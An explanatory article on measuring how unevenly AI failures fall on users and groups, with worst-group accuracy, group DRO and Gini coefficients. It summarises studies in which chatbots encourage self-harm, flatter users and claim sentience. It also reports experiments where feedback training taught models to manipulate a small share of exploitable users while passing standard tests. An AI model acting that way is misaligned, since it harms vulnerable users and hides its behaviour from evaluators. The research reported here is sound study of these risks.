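In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) counted the same failures both ways. They paid 1,252 people in four countries to donate their ChatGPT histories, which contained 15,555 health conversations from 754 users. Another AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored the safety of each response from 1 to 7. A conversation counted as high-risk if any response scored 3 or less.

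| Country | Health conversations that were high-risk | Users with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| India | 21.5% | 58.3% |
| Nigeria | 20.6% | 51.6% |
| Brazil | 22.3% | 58.5% |
| Pakistan | 26.3% | 61.7% |

The share of users who had at least one high-risk conversation is more than twice the share of conversations that were high-risk, but much lower than it would be if the risk were spread evenly. The 754 users averaged about 21 health conversations each. If every user had had 21, each with an independent 22% chance of being high-risk, more than 99% of users would have had at least one.

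Differences in both use and risk probably contributed to the unevenness. In Brazil, 107 users accounted for at least 60% of the health conversations. Conversations about managing a medical condition were high-risk 40% to 48% of the time, compared with 8% to 12% for general health information. Measuring how much use and risk each contributed would require results for each user.

Longer conversations are also more likely to be classed as high-risk, because a single unsafe response is enough. If each response had a 5% chance of being unsafe, a conversation with five responses would be high-risk 23% of the time and one with 20 responses 64% of the time. The high-risk share rose with each main model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, and Roy Chowdhury and Garimella list longer conversations among the possible reasons.

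Whether a response is a failure can also depend on who receives it. Advice to fast may be harmless for most adults but dangerous for someone with an ulcer or an eating disorder. The researchers therefore rescored 5,657 conversations, giving the judge a profile of what the user had revealed in earlier conversations. About a quarter of the conversations first rated low-risk were now rated high-risk. Ratings of fitness conversations changed most, from 28–38% high-risk to 55–68%, depending on the country.

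A test that uses the same prompts without any user history would miss these failures. The size of the increase is less certain, because heavy users may look more at risk partly because their longer histories give the judge more facts that could conflict with the advice. The scores are also an AI judge's estimates of risk, and the researchers had no data on users' health outcomes.

### Users in crisis and failures by the model

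OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress. These estimates are easy to mistake for failure rates, but they measure distress among users, not how often ChatGPT responds badly to it.

| Sign in the conversation | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
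| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The first two rows describe the condition of users, and ChatGPT may have responded well to all of those users. The third row is less clear-cut because a chatbot's behavior can encourage attachment, but it doesn't count bad responses either.

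If both columns cover the same week and use the same criteria, their ratio gives the number of flagged messages per flagged user as a fraction of the messages an average user sends. For psychosis or mania, that fraction is one seventh, so if an average user sends 35 messages a week, a flagged user averages about five flagged messages. The calculation doesn't work for suicide, because the criteria for users and messages differ.

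The share of users affected also depends on the period counted. Suppose the same group of people used ChatGPT every week for a year, and 0.07% of them showed signs of psychosis or mania each week. The yearly share would be 0.07% if the same people showed signs every week, but about 3.6% if no one showed them in more than one week.

Detection errors also make such rare events hard to measure. If the true weekly share were 0.02% and the detector wrongly flagged one in 2,000 of the other users, the measured share would still be 0.07%. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives to find enough of the real cases.

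OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 had reduced unsatisfactory responses in real use by about 65% for severe mental health symptoms and for suicide, and by about 80% for emotional reliance. It gave no starting rates, so these percentages can't show how many people received a bad response. On a deliberately difficult test of mental health conversations, the updated model behaved as intended 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the previous version. OpenAI warns that error rates on such tests do not represent ordinary traffic.

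Even small shares of ChatGPT's users amount to many people. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million. If the October 2025 shares still held, about 630,000 people a week would show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.35 million explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

Researchers have little comparable data for other chatbots. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) applies OpenAI's 0.15% to all the main chatbots, and notes that no equivalent figure was available for Google's Gemini as of May 2026. Using OpenAI's figure for every chatbot is a reasonable stopgap, but the estimate could be very inaccurate if different products attract different users.

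### Chat logs from people with delusions

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied the conversations of 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. All the logs showed evidence of delusional thinking. The researchers labeled users' and chatbots' messages separately, which distinguishes a user's condition from a model's failure. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs.

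Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. Only the responses that encouraged or facilitated self-harm are clearly failures, although a missing referral could also count as one under a stricter test.

Even among these 19 people, use was very uneven. The heaviest user accounted for 121,415 of the 391,562 messages, or 31%, and the two heaviest for 48%. The Gini coefficient of the message counts is about 0.62. If the heaviest user's rate of some behavior were 10 percentage points higher, the rate over all messages would rise by 3.1 points, but the average of the 19 users' rates would rise by only 0.5 points. Moore and colleagues averaged across users in their main comparison of categories, where chatbots showed sycophancy (excessive flattery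 or agreement) in more than 70% of their messages.

Correcting for exposure can also hide harm if failures make people use the system more. In the logs, conversations continued on average more than twice as long after a message in which either side expressed romantic interest as after other messages. They also tended to continue longer after the chatbot had presented itself as sentient. These are correlations, and people who were already deeply involved might simply have had longer conversations of this kind. But if such messages do keep people talking, a user might send twice as many messages because of a failure, and so meet twice as many failures. Their relative risk would be unchanged, so dividing by use would hide the additional harm.

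Because the study includes only people who reported harm, it can't show how common such cases are or whether heavy use caused them. That would require logs from equally heavy users who were not harmed.

### Disempowerment in real conversations

Sampling ordinary conversations avoids this selection problem. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could disempower a user in one of three ways:

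- by distorting the user's beliefs about reality
- by replacing the user's own value judgments
- by leading the user to act against their own values

An AI model rated the potential for each as none, mild, moderate or severe. For distorted beliefs, leaving a minor factual error uncorrected counts as mild, validating a questionable belief as moderate, and confirming a delusion or inventing information as severe.

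Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140 of the 1.5 million. The severe rates for the other two kinds were lower but above 0.01%. The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user expressing regret. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. Both are probably underestimates, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so.

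The rates varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% in software development. Software development accounted for about 40% of all use, so an average over all Claude conversations depends heavily on what share of them are about programming.

About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. The share of conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose steadily with the user's vulnerability and with their dependence on the chatbot. Among these conversations, signs of actual harm were also more common when users were more vulnerable or more dependent.

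This is good evidence that the risk falls more heavily on vulnerable and dependent users, but part of the link with dependence may come from overlapping definitions. A user who hands many decisions to the AI scores high on potential for distorted actions, and bringing many problems to the AI is also a sign of dependence. The scale for distorted beliefs is a better measure of model failure because it mainly rates what the AI does.

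The study counts conversations, so it cannot by itself give a Gini coefficient over users. For privacy reasons, the researchers could analyze only single transcripts. The 1,140 severe conversations might have come from 1,140 people or from 100 people who returned repeatedly. If users averaged ten conversations that week, 0.76% of users would have been affected in the first case and about 0.07% in the second.

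Sharma and colleagues also found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Training a model directly on users' ratings could therefore encourage such conversations.

### Training a model to single out a few users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested training on user feedback with simulated users. In one experiment, a chatbot based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct acted as a therapist for people tempted by acts such as drug use, violence or theft. Some users were exploitable, meaning they would reward the chatbot for encouraging them to give in, while the rest preferred sound advice. The prompt included a short description of each user, suggesting that the user was either gullible and dependent on the chatbot or independent.

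The training repeats the following steps:

1. The chatbot answers a batch of users.
2. Another language model predicts how each user would rate the answer.
3. Training makes answers like the best-rated ones more likely and answers like the worst-rated ones less likely.

Encouraging everyone would earn the chatbot poor ratings from most users, and giving everyone sound advice would miss the high ratings that exploitable users give for encouragement. The chatbot gets the best ratings by treating the two groups differently, which the descriptions make possible. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, it learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users and behave normally with the rest.

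So few users may have such an effect because of how this method selects its training examples. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026), each round collected 160 conversations but trained on only the ten best-rated and ten worst-rated. With 2% of users exploitable, a round would include about three of them. If they gave some of the highest ratings, they could supply nearly a third of the good examples.

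The change would barely affect an average over all users. If the trained chatbot harmed every exploitable user and no one else, its average failure rate would be 2%, with a Gini coefficient of 0.98 and a worst-5% share of 100%. On a harm scale from 1 to 10, the average would rise from 1 to at most 1.18.

Standard tests can miss the problem if none of their prompts contain the cues that trigger the behavior. When 2% of users were exploitable, the trained chatbot scored the same as the original model on tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Concentration measures wouldn't help, because they can only describe failures that a test has produced. Williams and colleagues found that another language model could often detect openly harmful answers, but only the developer can run this check on the conversations used in training.

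Mixing safety examples into the training data didn't prevent the behavior, even when they made up 75% of the data, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests, which made the problem harder to notice.

The simulation shows that this kind of training can produce extreme concentration, but not how often it does so in practice. The users were simulated, the chatbot was small, and the prompts described users in ways that real conversations might not. The result still held when the description didn't call exploitable users gullible.

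Eshuijs and colleagues later repeated parts of the experiment with 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They used a different training method, GRPO, and three settings: therapy, general advice and politics. They measured how much more harmfully each model treated exploitable users than other users. In one example, a trained model told an aspiring fashion model who wanted approval for smoking to "go for it", but helped a cautious new parent look for other ways to manage stress.

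Larger models were less likely to exploit users in the therapy setting but more likely to do so in the advice and politics settings. The correlation between model size and the largest gap in treatment was −0.84 for therapy, 0.81 for advice and 0.72 for politics. In further experiments, presenting the chatbot as a therapist seemed to make larger models more cautious. When only a user's writing style revealed their need for approval, larger models were better at detecting and exploiting it.

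These experiments support the finding that models can learn to treat exploitable users differently. They don't test whether 2% of users is enough for this to happen, because half of the users were exploitable. Each training run used 600 examples, so a 2% share would have meant about 12 exploitable users. GRPO also compares several answers to the same prompt instead of selecting the best-rated conversations from a large batch, so a small group of exploitable users might have less influence.

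Some chatbots fail vulnerable users much more evenly. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) tested chatbots with simulated users in crisis, running ten conversations for each combination of user and chatbot. A conversation counted as highly harmful if it contained at least five warning signs. When the simulated users were planning suicide, 70% to 100% of each user's conversations with the companion apps Character.AI and Replika were highly harmful. No set of rates in that range can have a Gini coefficient above 0.09. The coefficient is low because nearly everyone gets bad responses, so it doesn't show that the apps are safe. Among general chatbots, Grok's rate was 100% for every simulated user at this stage, while Gemini, GPT and Claude had lower rates that varied more between users.

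### Gini coefficients over languages and users

In *Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology* (2022), Khanuja, Ruder and Talukdar proposed using the Gini coefficient to measure how equally language technology serves speakers of Indian languages. They calculated it from performance scores such as accuracy, not from errors, and gave each language equal weight. A separate measure weighted performance by the number of speakers.

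Their list of 23 languages shows how much these choices matter. Seven of the languages, including Bodo and Konkani, each have fewer than 4 million speakers and together have about 1.2% of the total, which counts people once for each language they speak. If a system worked perfectly in the other 16 languages and always failed in these seven, the coefficient could take almost any value, depending on the choices made.

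| | Each language counts equally | Weighted by speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Gini of accuracy | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Gini of errors | 0.70 | 0.99 |

*PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) calculated a Gini coefficient over users for personalized reward models. A reward model predicts which of two answers a person will prefer, and developers use its scores to train chatbots. Such models tend to be less accurate for people with unusual preferences, who are rare in the training data. PAFO trains a specialized model for each group of users, then trains a single model to imitate them all.

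On the Personal-LLM data set, PAFO reduced the reported Gini coefficient from 0.102 to 0.070. Under the standard method, accuracy was 56.7% for users with minority preferences and 87.9% for the majority. The overall average of 83.2% implies that the minority made up about 15% of users and had about 39% of the errors. That gap between the two groups alone would give errors a Gini coefficient of at least 0.24, so the reported coefficients must describe how unevenly accuracy is distributed, not errors.

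Converting the published coefficients to errors changes the ranking. The conversion assumes that the overall accuracy is the average of the users' accuracies.

| Method | Average accuracy | Gini of accuracy | Gini of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.2% | 0.102 | 0.51 |
| P-RLHF, an earlier personalized method | 86.5% | 0.078 | 0.50 |
| Giving some users more weight in training | 87.6% | 0.074 | 0.52 |
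| PAFO | 88.7% | 0.070 | 0.55 |

Of the four methods, PAFO has the most even accuracy but the most concentrated errors. It is still the best choice here because it raised accuracy to the highest level for both groups, 75.0% for the minority and 91.1% for the majority. The minority's share of the errors also fell, from about 39% under the standard method to 33%, so the rise in the Gini coefficient of errors must come from differences between users within the two groups, some of which may be due to chance.

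## Worst-group accuracy

To calculate worst-group accuracy, a tester divides the evaluation set into groups in advance, scores each group separately and reports the lowest accuracy. In the earlier comparison of reward models, the Gini coefficient of errors rose even though accuracy improved most for users with minority preferences. Worst-group accuracy rose from 56.7% to 75.0%, which reflects that improvement directly.

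Worst-group accuracy depends on both how often a system fails and how unevenly its failures are spread across groups. A system that fails on 20% of the inputs in every group has a worst-group accuracy of 80%, and so does one that fails on 20% of the inputs in one small group and never elsewhere. The gap between average and worst-group accuracy is zero for the first system and almost 20 percentage points for the second.

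### Why a model learns the background

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, the most widely used test of worst-group accuracy. Its images are photographs of birds pasted onto new backgrounds, and a model has to decide whether each bird is a waterbird or a landbird. The backgrounds show either water or land, which gives four groups of images. The background matches the bird in about 95% of the 4,795 training images, and the smallest group, waterbirds on land, has only 56 images.

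A model that looked only at the background would therefore get about 95% of the training images right. The background also seems easier to recognize than the bird. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimated how clearly each feature stands out to a standard image model in a variant of Waterbirds. The estimates imply that the model could identify the background almost every time, but the bird only about 93% of the time.

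With ordinary training, Sagawa and colleagues' model reached 97.3% average accuracy on new images with the same mix of groups, but only 60.0% on its worst group. If that group was waterbirds on land, it made up 1.2% of the images but about 17% of the failures. Raising the group's accuracy to the model's average would have added less than half a percentage point to that average.

The model classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. It could do this by memorizing the exceptions, which doesn't help with new ones.

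### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all training examples. Sagawa and colleagues instead used group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which minimizes the highest average loss of any group. If L_g is the average loss in group g and θ stands for the model's parameters, the objective is

minimize over θ: max over g of L_g(θ)

An equivalent version gives each group a weight q_g, with the weights adding up to 1, and minimizes the largest value that Σ q_g L_g(θ) can take for any choice of weights. That value is largest when all the weight is on the worst group. The training moves the weights in that direction gradually, by repeating four steps:

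1. Draw an example from one of the groups and calculate the model's loss on it.
2. Multiply that group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a small constant.
3. Rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Adjust the model to reduce the loss on the example, with a step proportional to the group's weight.

Suppose η is 0.01 and four groups each start with a weight of 0.25. If one group's loss stays at 2 while the others' losses stay near zero, 100 updates on that group raise its weight to about 0.71.

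Group DRO wasn't enough by itself. A large network can fit every training image, so the training loss is close to zero in all the groups and reweighting them has little effect. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs used here to test whether a model can recognize blond hair, group DRO had the same worst-group accuracy as ordinary training, 41.1%. It worked much better when the researchers kept the network from fitting the training data perfectly, either by penalizing large parameters or by stopping the training early. They also added a term C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant, because models usually generalize worse from small groups.

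| Training method on Waterbirds, after tuning | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Highest possible share of failures on waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.0% | 63.7% | 14% |
| Sampling all groups equally often | 95.1% | 88.0% | 3% |
| Group DRO | 93.5% | 91.4% | 2% |

Group DRO raised the overall failure rate from 3.0% to 6.5% but cut the worst group's failure rate from 36.3% to 8.6%. The ordinary model fails less often on average for a user whose photographs have the same mix of groups as the training data. Group DRO is the safer choice if nobody knows what mix the system will receive, or if failures on the rare group are especially harmful.

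### Results in 2025 and 2026

Newer methods have improved on group DRO, and some need no group labels. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) sorts methods by whether they need group labels during training, only when choosing between trained models, or never. In *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025), To, Wilson and colleagues describe a method that works without group labels. They train a network in the ordinary way, then replace its last layer with 15 small classifiers and push each one to rely on different features.

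| Data set | Ordinary training | To and colleagues' method, no group labels |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 77.9% | 94.1% |
| CelebA (blond hair) | 66.5% | 84.6% |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 75.6% | 76.8% |
| MultiNLI (whether one sentence implies another) | 66.5% | 70.9% |
| CivilComments (toxic online comments) | 69.4% | 68.9% |
| NICO++ (objects in unfamiliar contexts) | 33.3% | 50.0% |

Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is now high, but on several other data sets models still fail on the worst group about a third of the time or more. Group labels helped a lot on CelebA, where the same method reached 90.3%, but not much on CivilComments, where the best method in the comparison reached 72.0%. The NICO++ figures were identical in every run and are simple fractions, which suggests that the worst group has only a handful of test images. If so, a single image can change the score by many points.

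Methods usually need at least a few training examples of the rare groups to do well on Waterbirds. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026), group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 82.2% when the training set contained all four groups and 27.6% when the two rare ones were missing. Group DRO can't give more weight to a group with no examples. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports a worst-group accuracy above 90% even when the background matched the bird in every training image. Its method starts from models trained on images and captions, and those models had probably already seen waterbirds on land.

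A small sample may also represent a rare group badly. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, point out that group DRO allows the proportions of the groups to change but assumes that each group looks the same in training and in use. They found that leading methods failed when they changed how the rare groups were divided between training and testing. *Mind the Tail* (2026) compared two small Waterbirds training sets with the same number of images from each group. Worst-group accuracy was 64.0% with easy examples and 52.2% with difficult ones.

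Published scores also depend heavily on the rest of the training procedure. Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, obtained 65.4% on Waterbirds with a version of group DRO that retrains only a network's last layer, compared with the published 91.4% for the full method. This gap is a reason to compare methods only within the same experiment. It isn't a failed replication, because their setup was deliberately simple.

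### Small groups with very high failure rates

A Gini coefficient can barely reflect a small group that the system always fails. Suppose a system always fails on one input in 10,000 and fails 1% of the time on all the others. The Gini coefficient of its failure probabilities is about 0.01, which makes them look almost perfectly even. If the tester has defined those rare inputs as a group, worst-group accuracy is 0%. The two systems described earlier both have a Gini coefficient of 0.33, but their worst-group accuracies are 50% and 97.5%.

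The measure is also useful when nearly everyone gets bad results. The companion apps that responded harmfully to most simulated users in crisis had a Gini coefficient close to zero, but their worst-group accuracy would be very low.

Ignoring group size gives the metric these advantages, but it is also a weakness. A group of ten users counts as much as a group of ten million, and an improvement for any group other than the worst leaves the score unchanged. Reports of worst-group accuracy should therefore include the size of the worst group and the average failure rate.

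### Groups that nobody defined

A more serious limitation is that the tester has to define the groups in advance. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) showed how much this can matter, using a model that looks for 14 conditions in chest X-rays, including pneumothorax (collapsed lung). The model's AUC for pneumothorax, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, was 0.87.

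A radiologist reviewing the model's errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain. Doctors insert this tube to treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), so it often appears in X-rays of patients already receiving treatment. In the test set, 80% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. The model apparently relied on the drain much as the Waterbirds model relied on the background.

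An untreated patient's life may depend on the diagnosis, so the failures were concentrated where they were most severe. A worst-group score by age, sex or hospital could easily have missed this, because the data had no label for drains until the radiologist added one.

The same study found a milder case in a model for detecting hip fractures. The model detected 98.1% of 643 fractures and missed about 12. Cervical fractures, one type of hip fracture, made up 13% of the total but about 7 of the 12 it missed.

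Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared three ways to find hidden groups:

- Experts can list and label finer groups before testing, but this is slow and limited to groups they think of.
- An auditor can look for patterns among the errors, as the radiologist did, but may overlook rare groups.
- An algorithm can cluster the inputs by how the model represents them internally, and a person can then inspect clusters with high error rates.

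Clustering worked well for the chest drains. Only 17% of the X-rays in the high-error cluster had a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. But on a separate set of shoulder, arm and hand X-rays, the clusters barely separated the groups the radiologist had found.

*Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically important failures don't always match the information developers have about their images. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) identifies a problem with clustering. Training encourages a network to ignore irrelevant differences, such as how a machine acquired the image, so those differences may not show up in its internal representations even when they cause failures.

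Running a system repeatedly on each input can reveal which inputs its failures are concentrated on, even if no one has sorted the inputs into groups. Someone still has to work out what those inputs have in common.

### The lowest of many scores

Defining more groups makes it less likely that an important one is missing, but it also lowers the worst score by chance. Suppose a system's true accuracy is 90% on every group. Some groups will still happen to score below 90% on the test, and worst-group accuracy is the lowest of those scores.

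| Number of groups | Expected lowest accuracy with 50 test items per group | With 500 test items per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 4 | 85.5% | 88.6% |
| 10 | 83.1% | 87.9% |
| 100 | 78.1% | 86.5% |

With 100 groups of 50 items, a system that is equally reliable on every group appears to fail more than twice as often on its worst group as on average. A tester comparing two systems should use the same groups and the same number of items for both, since otherwise the system tested on more, smaller groups will look worse.

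In *Stylized Meta-Album*, Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025) studied this problem on images they had redrawn in different visual styles. Each of their 12 data sets has 20 classes and 20 styles, which makes 400 groups. For their experiments, they chose K classes and K styles, giving K² groups, and made one style much more common than the others in each class.

As K increased, worst-group accuracy on some data sets fell almost to zero while average accuracy stayed fairly high. At K = 12, none of the methods that work without group labels did significantly better than ordinary training on any of the eight data sets. Mussard and colleagues suggest that more variety helps ordinary training rely less on style. That may be true, but worst-group accuracy could also have hidden real differences between methods on the hardest data sets, because nearly every method scored close to zero there.

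A noisy score is also a poor guide for choosing a model's training settings. The researchers therefore tried choosing settings by the average accuracy of the three worst groups, then measured ordinary worst-group accuracy on separate test images. Three groups out of 64 is about 5%, so the three-group average is close to a tail average over groups.

| Data set, with 64 groups | Settings chosen by average accuracy | By worst-group accuracy | By the three worst groups |
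|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 85.3% | 84.2% | 94.2% |
| Plants | 64.3% | 59.5% | 66.9% |
| Aerial images | 56.9% | 55.5% | 59.1% |
| Dogs | 31.2% | 34.9% | 34.3% |
| Airplanes | 19.8% | 21.5% | 22.7% |
| Textures | 5.4% | 4.3% | 6.6% |

Choosing by average accuracy on the three worst groups beat choosing by accuracy on the single worst group on every data set except Dogs, although the differences for Dogs and Airplanes are within the margin of error. On four of the six data sets, choosing by overall average accuracy also led to higher worst-group accuracy than choosing by worst-group accuracy did. Results were mixed with 4 or 16 groups, so the evidence favors the three-group average mainly for tests with many groups.

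Averaging the accuracy of the three lowest-scoring groups reduces the noise but doesn't remove the bias from selecting groups for their low scores. Applying the split check described earlier to each group's test items removes that bias.

### Unevenness between and within groups

Group scores also say nothing about differences between members of the same group. Generalized entropy indices, which economists use to study income inequality, measure both kinds of difference on one scale. For n units with losses xᵢ and mean μ, the index is

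E_α = Σ [(xᵢ/μ)^α − 1] / (nα(α − 1))

for any constant α other than 0 or 1. A higher α gives more weight to the largest losses. With α = 2, the index is half the squared ratio of the standard deviation to the mean.

Unlike the Gini coefficient, the index splits exactly into two parts:

E_α = Σ_g (n_g/n)(μ_g/μ)^α E_α(group g) + E_α(every unit at its group's mean)

The sum over groups is the unevenness within them, and the last term is the unevenness between them.

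Suppose five of the ten users from the section on the Lorenz curve write in one language and have 0, 0, 0, 1 and 4 failures, while the other five write in another and have 0, 0, 1, 2 and 12.

| Source of unevenness (α = 2) | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Between the two languages | 0.125 |
| Within the first language | 0.150 |
| Within the second language | 1.300 |
| Total | 1.575 |

Users of the second language have three times as many failures on average, but only 8% of the unevenness is between the languages. Most of it comes from one user. With α = 2, the 8% share is the same for successes as for failures, because switching from one to the other scales the between-language and within-language parts by the same factor. This is an advantage over the Gini coefficient, although the total unevenness still changes.

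Reducing unevenness between groups can increase unevenness within them. Suppose two users in one group each have a 2% failure rate and two in another group each have 4%. An update changes the rates to 0% and 6% in the first group and 3% for both users in the second. The average failure rate is still 3%, the difference between the groups has disappeared, and worst-group accuracy has risen from 96% to 97%. But total unevenness has risen from 0.06 to 0.25, and the worst-served user now has a failure rate of 6% instead of 4%.

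*A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness* proves a general version of this. Total unevenness is the sum of unevenness between groups and unevenness within them. Among systems that meet some accuracy requirement, any system with less unevenness between groups than the one with the lowest total must therefore have more within them, by at least the same amount.

The researchers also found the effect in data on 5,786 criminal defendants, using a model that predicts whether a person will commit a crime within two years. They measured benefits instead of failures: 2 for someone wrongly rated low-risk, 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for someone wrongly rated high-risk. They then trained the model under increasingly strict requirements that white and non-white defendants be wrongly rated high-risk equally often. Unevenness between the groups fell, but unevenness among white defendants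 rose almost steadily. Over part of the range, total unevenness rose too.

Differences between groups were only a small fraction of the total in these data, partly because each person received a single prediction, so the part within groups also includes chance. The system described earlier fails half the time on 1% of inputs and 1% of the time on the rest, so all the unevenness in its failure probabilities is between those two groups. With one pass/fail run per input, however, differences between the groups would account for only about 16% of the measured unevenness. A tester needs repeated runs on each input before concluding that groups matter little.

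Splitting groups further either increases the measured share between groups or leaves it unchanged, and the share reaches 100% when each unit is its own group. Some of that increase is again due to chance.

### Does average accuracy track worst-group accuracy?

Two models with nearly the same average accuracy can have very different worst-group accuracies. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments on Waterbirds, an ordinary model whose training stopped early had an average accuracy of 93.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 6.7%. Their tuned group DRO model had 93.5% and 91.4%.

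A rare group barely affects the average, so a model can fail on the whole group and still have high average accuracy. If a group makes up a share s of the inputs and the average failure rate is f, the group's failure rate can be as high as f/s, up to 100%. For waterbirds on land, s is 1.2%, so a model with average accuracy below about 98.8% could be failing on every one of them.

Balanced accuracy, the plain mean of the group accuracies, is more informative because it weights every group equally. With m groups and a balanced accuracy of a, the worst group's failure rate is between 1 − a and m(1 − a). With four groups and a balanced accuracy of 92.5%, worst-group accuracy is therefore between 70% and 92.5%. With 100 groups, balanced accuracy can be 99% even if the system fails on every input in one group.

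Pan and colleagues trained models on many different mixes of four groups and found that balanced and worst-group accuracy generally rose together. They also used a simplified mathematical model to work out which change in the training mix would raise balanced accuracy fastest. They tested this method on four data sets, from three unbalanced starting points each. In all 12 cases, it gave a higher worst-group accuracy after 15 steps than moving towards equal groups did. In one of the CelebA cases, it reached 80.2%, compared with 69.3% for moving towards equal groups.

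Even so, a small difference in balanced accuracy can hide a larger one in worst-group accuracy. Pan and colleagues compared their method with an earlier way of choosing the training mix. Theirs was 0.7 percentage points better on balanced accuracy (92.5% against 91.8%) and 4.8 points better on worst-group accuracy (84.2% against 79.4%). They write that a general theoretical connection between the two measures "remains open". Their main experiments used only four groups, and the arithmetic above suggests that balanced accuracy would track worst-group accuracy less closely with more groups.

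A formal guarantee about the average can also hide a group with a high failure rate. Octadion and colleagues studied prediction sets, which list one or more possible answers and should include the right one at a stated rate, here 90%. On Waterbirds, with the same confidence threshold for every image, one ordinary model's sets included the right answer for 89% of all images but only 51% of waterbirds on land. Setting a separate threshold for each group raised the worst group's rate by up to 34.5 percentage points without retraining. The lowest rate among the four groups then averaged between 85.6% and 88.4%, depending on the model and data set, which is about as far below 90% as would be expected from chance alone.

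## Heavy-tailed losses and the limits of the Gini coefficient

When every failure counts as a loss of 1, no single failure can dominate the total. Losses in money or injuries have no such limit. In the Wisconsin insurance fund, one of 1,377 claims made up nearly half of a year's cost. For losses like these, the Gini coefficient is hard to estimate and a poor guide to how bad the worst ones can be.

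### The tail exponent

A loss distribution is heavy-tailed if its extremes thin out more slowly than in an exponential distribution. In an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, the chance of a loss above x is e^(−x), so a loss above 100 is about 10³⁹ times rarer than a loss above 10. Some heavy tails follow a power law instead. For large x,

P(loss > x) ≈ C × x^(−α)

where C is a constant and α is the tail exponent. With α = 1.5, a loss above 100 is only about 32 times rarer than a loss above 10. The smaller α is, the heavier the tail.

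The exponent α also determines whether the mean and variance are finite (Fontanari, Taleb and Cirillo, 2017, *Gini estimation under infinite variance*). If α is below 1, the mean is infinite. If α is between 1 and 2, the mean is finite but the variance is infinite. Real losses have some upper limit, but if that limit is far above any loss in the data, a sample behaves much as if there were no limit.

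Sample averages settle slowly when α is small, because very rare losses make up much of the mean. For the Pareto distribution, the simplest power law, Taleb and Douady (2014), in *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions*, give the share of the total that falls on the worst share q of losses:

share of the worst q = q^(1 − 1/α)

With α = 1.1, the largest 0.1% of losses account for 53% of the total. A sample of 1,000 losses contains one such loss on average, but 37% of samples that size contain none. Most samples therefore give an average that is too low, and a few give one that is far too high.

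When losses have finite variance, a sample 100 times as large cuts the typical error of the average by a factor of ten. With α between 1 and 2, the error shrinks in proportion to n^(−(1 − 1/α)), where n is the sample size. Cutting it by a factor of ten then takes 1,000 times as many losses at α = 1.5, and 100 billion times as many at α = 1.1.

### Three distributions with the same Gini coefficient

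Suppose three AI systems each have an average loss of 1 per output and a Gini coefficient of 0.5. The first system's losses follow an exponential distribution. The second's follow a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss is normally distributed, with a standard deviation σ of 0.954. The third's follow a Pareto distribution with α = 1.5.

| | Exponential | Lognormal | Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|
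| Average loss | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
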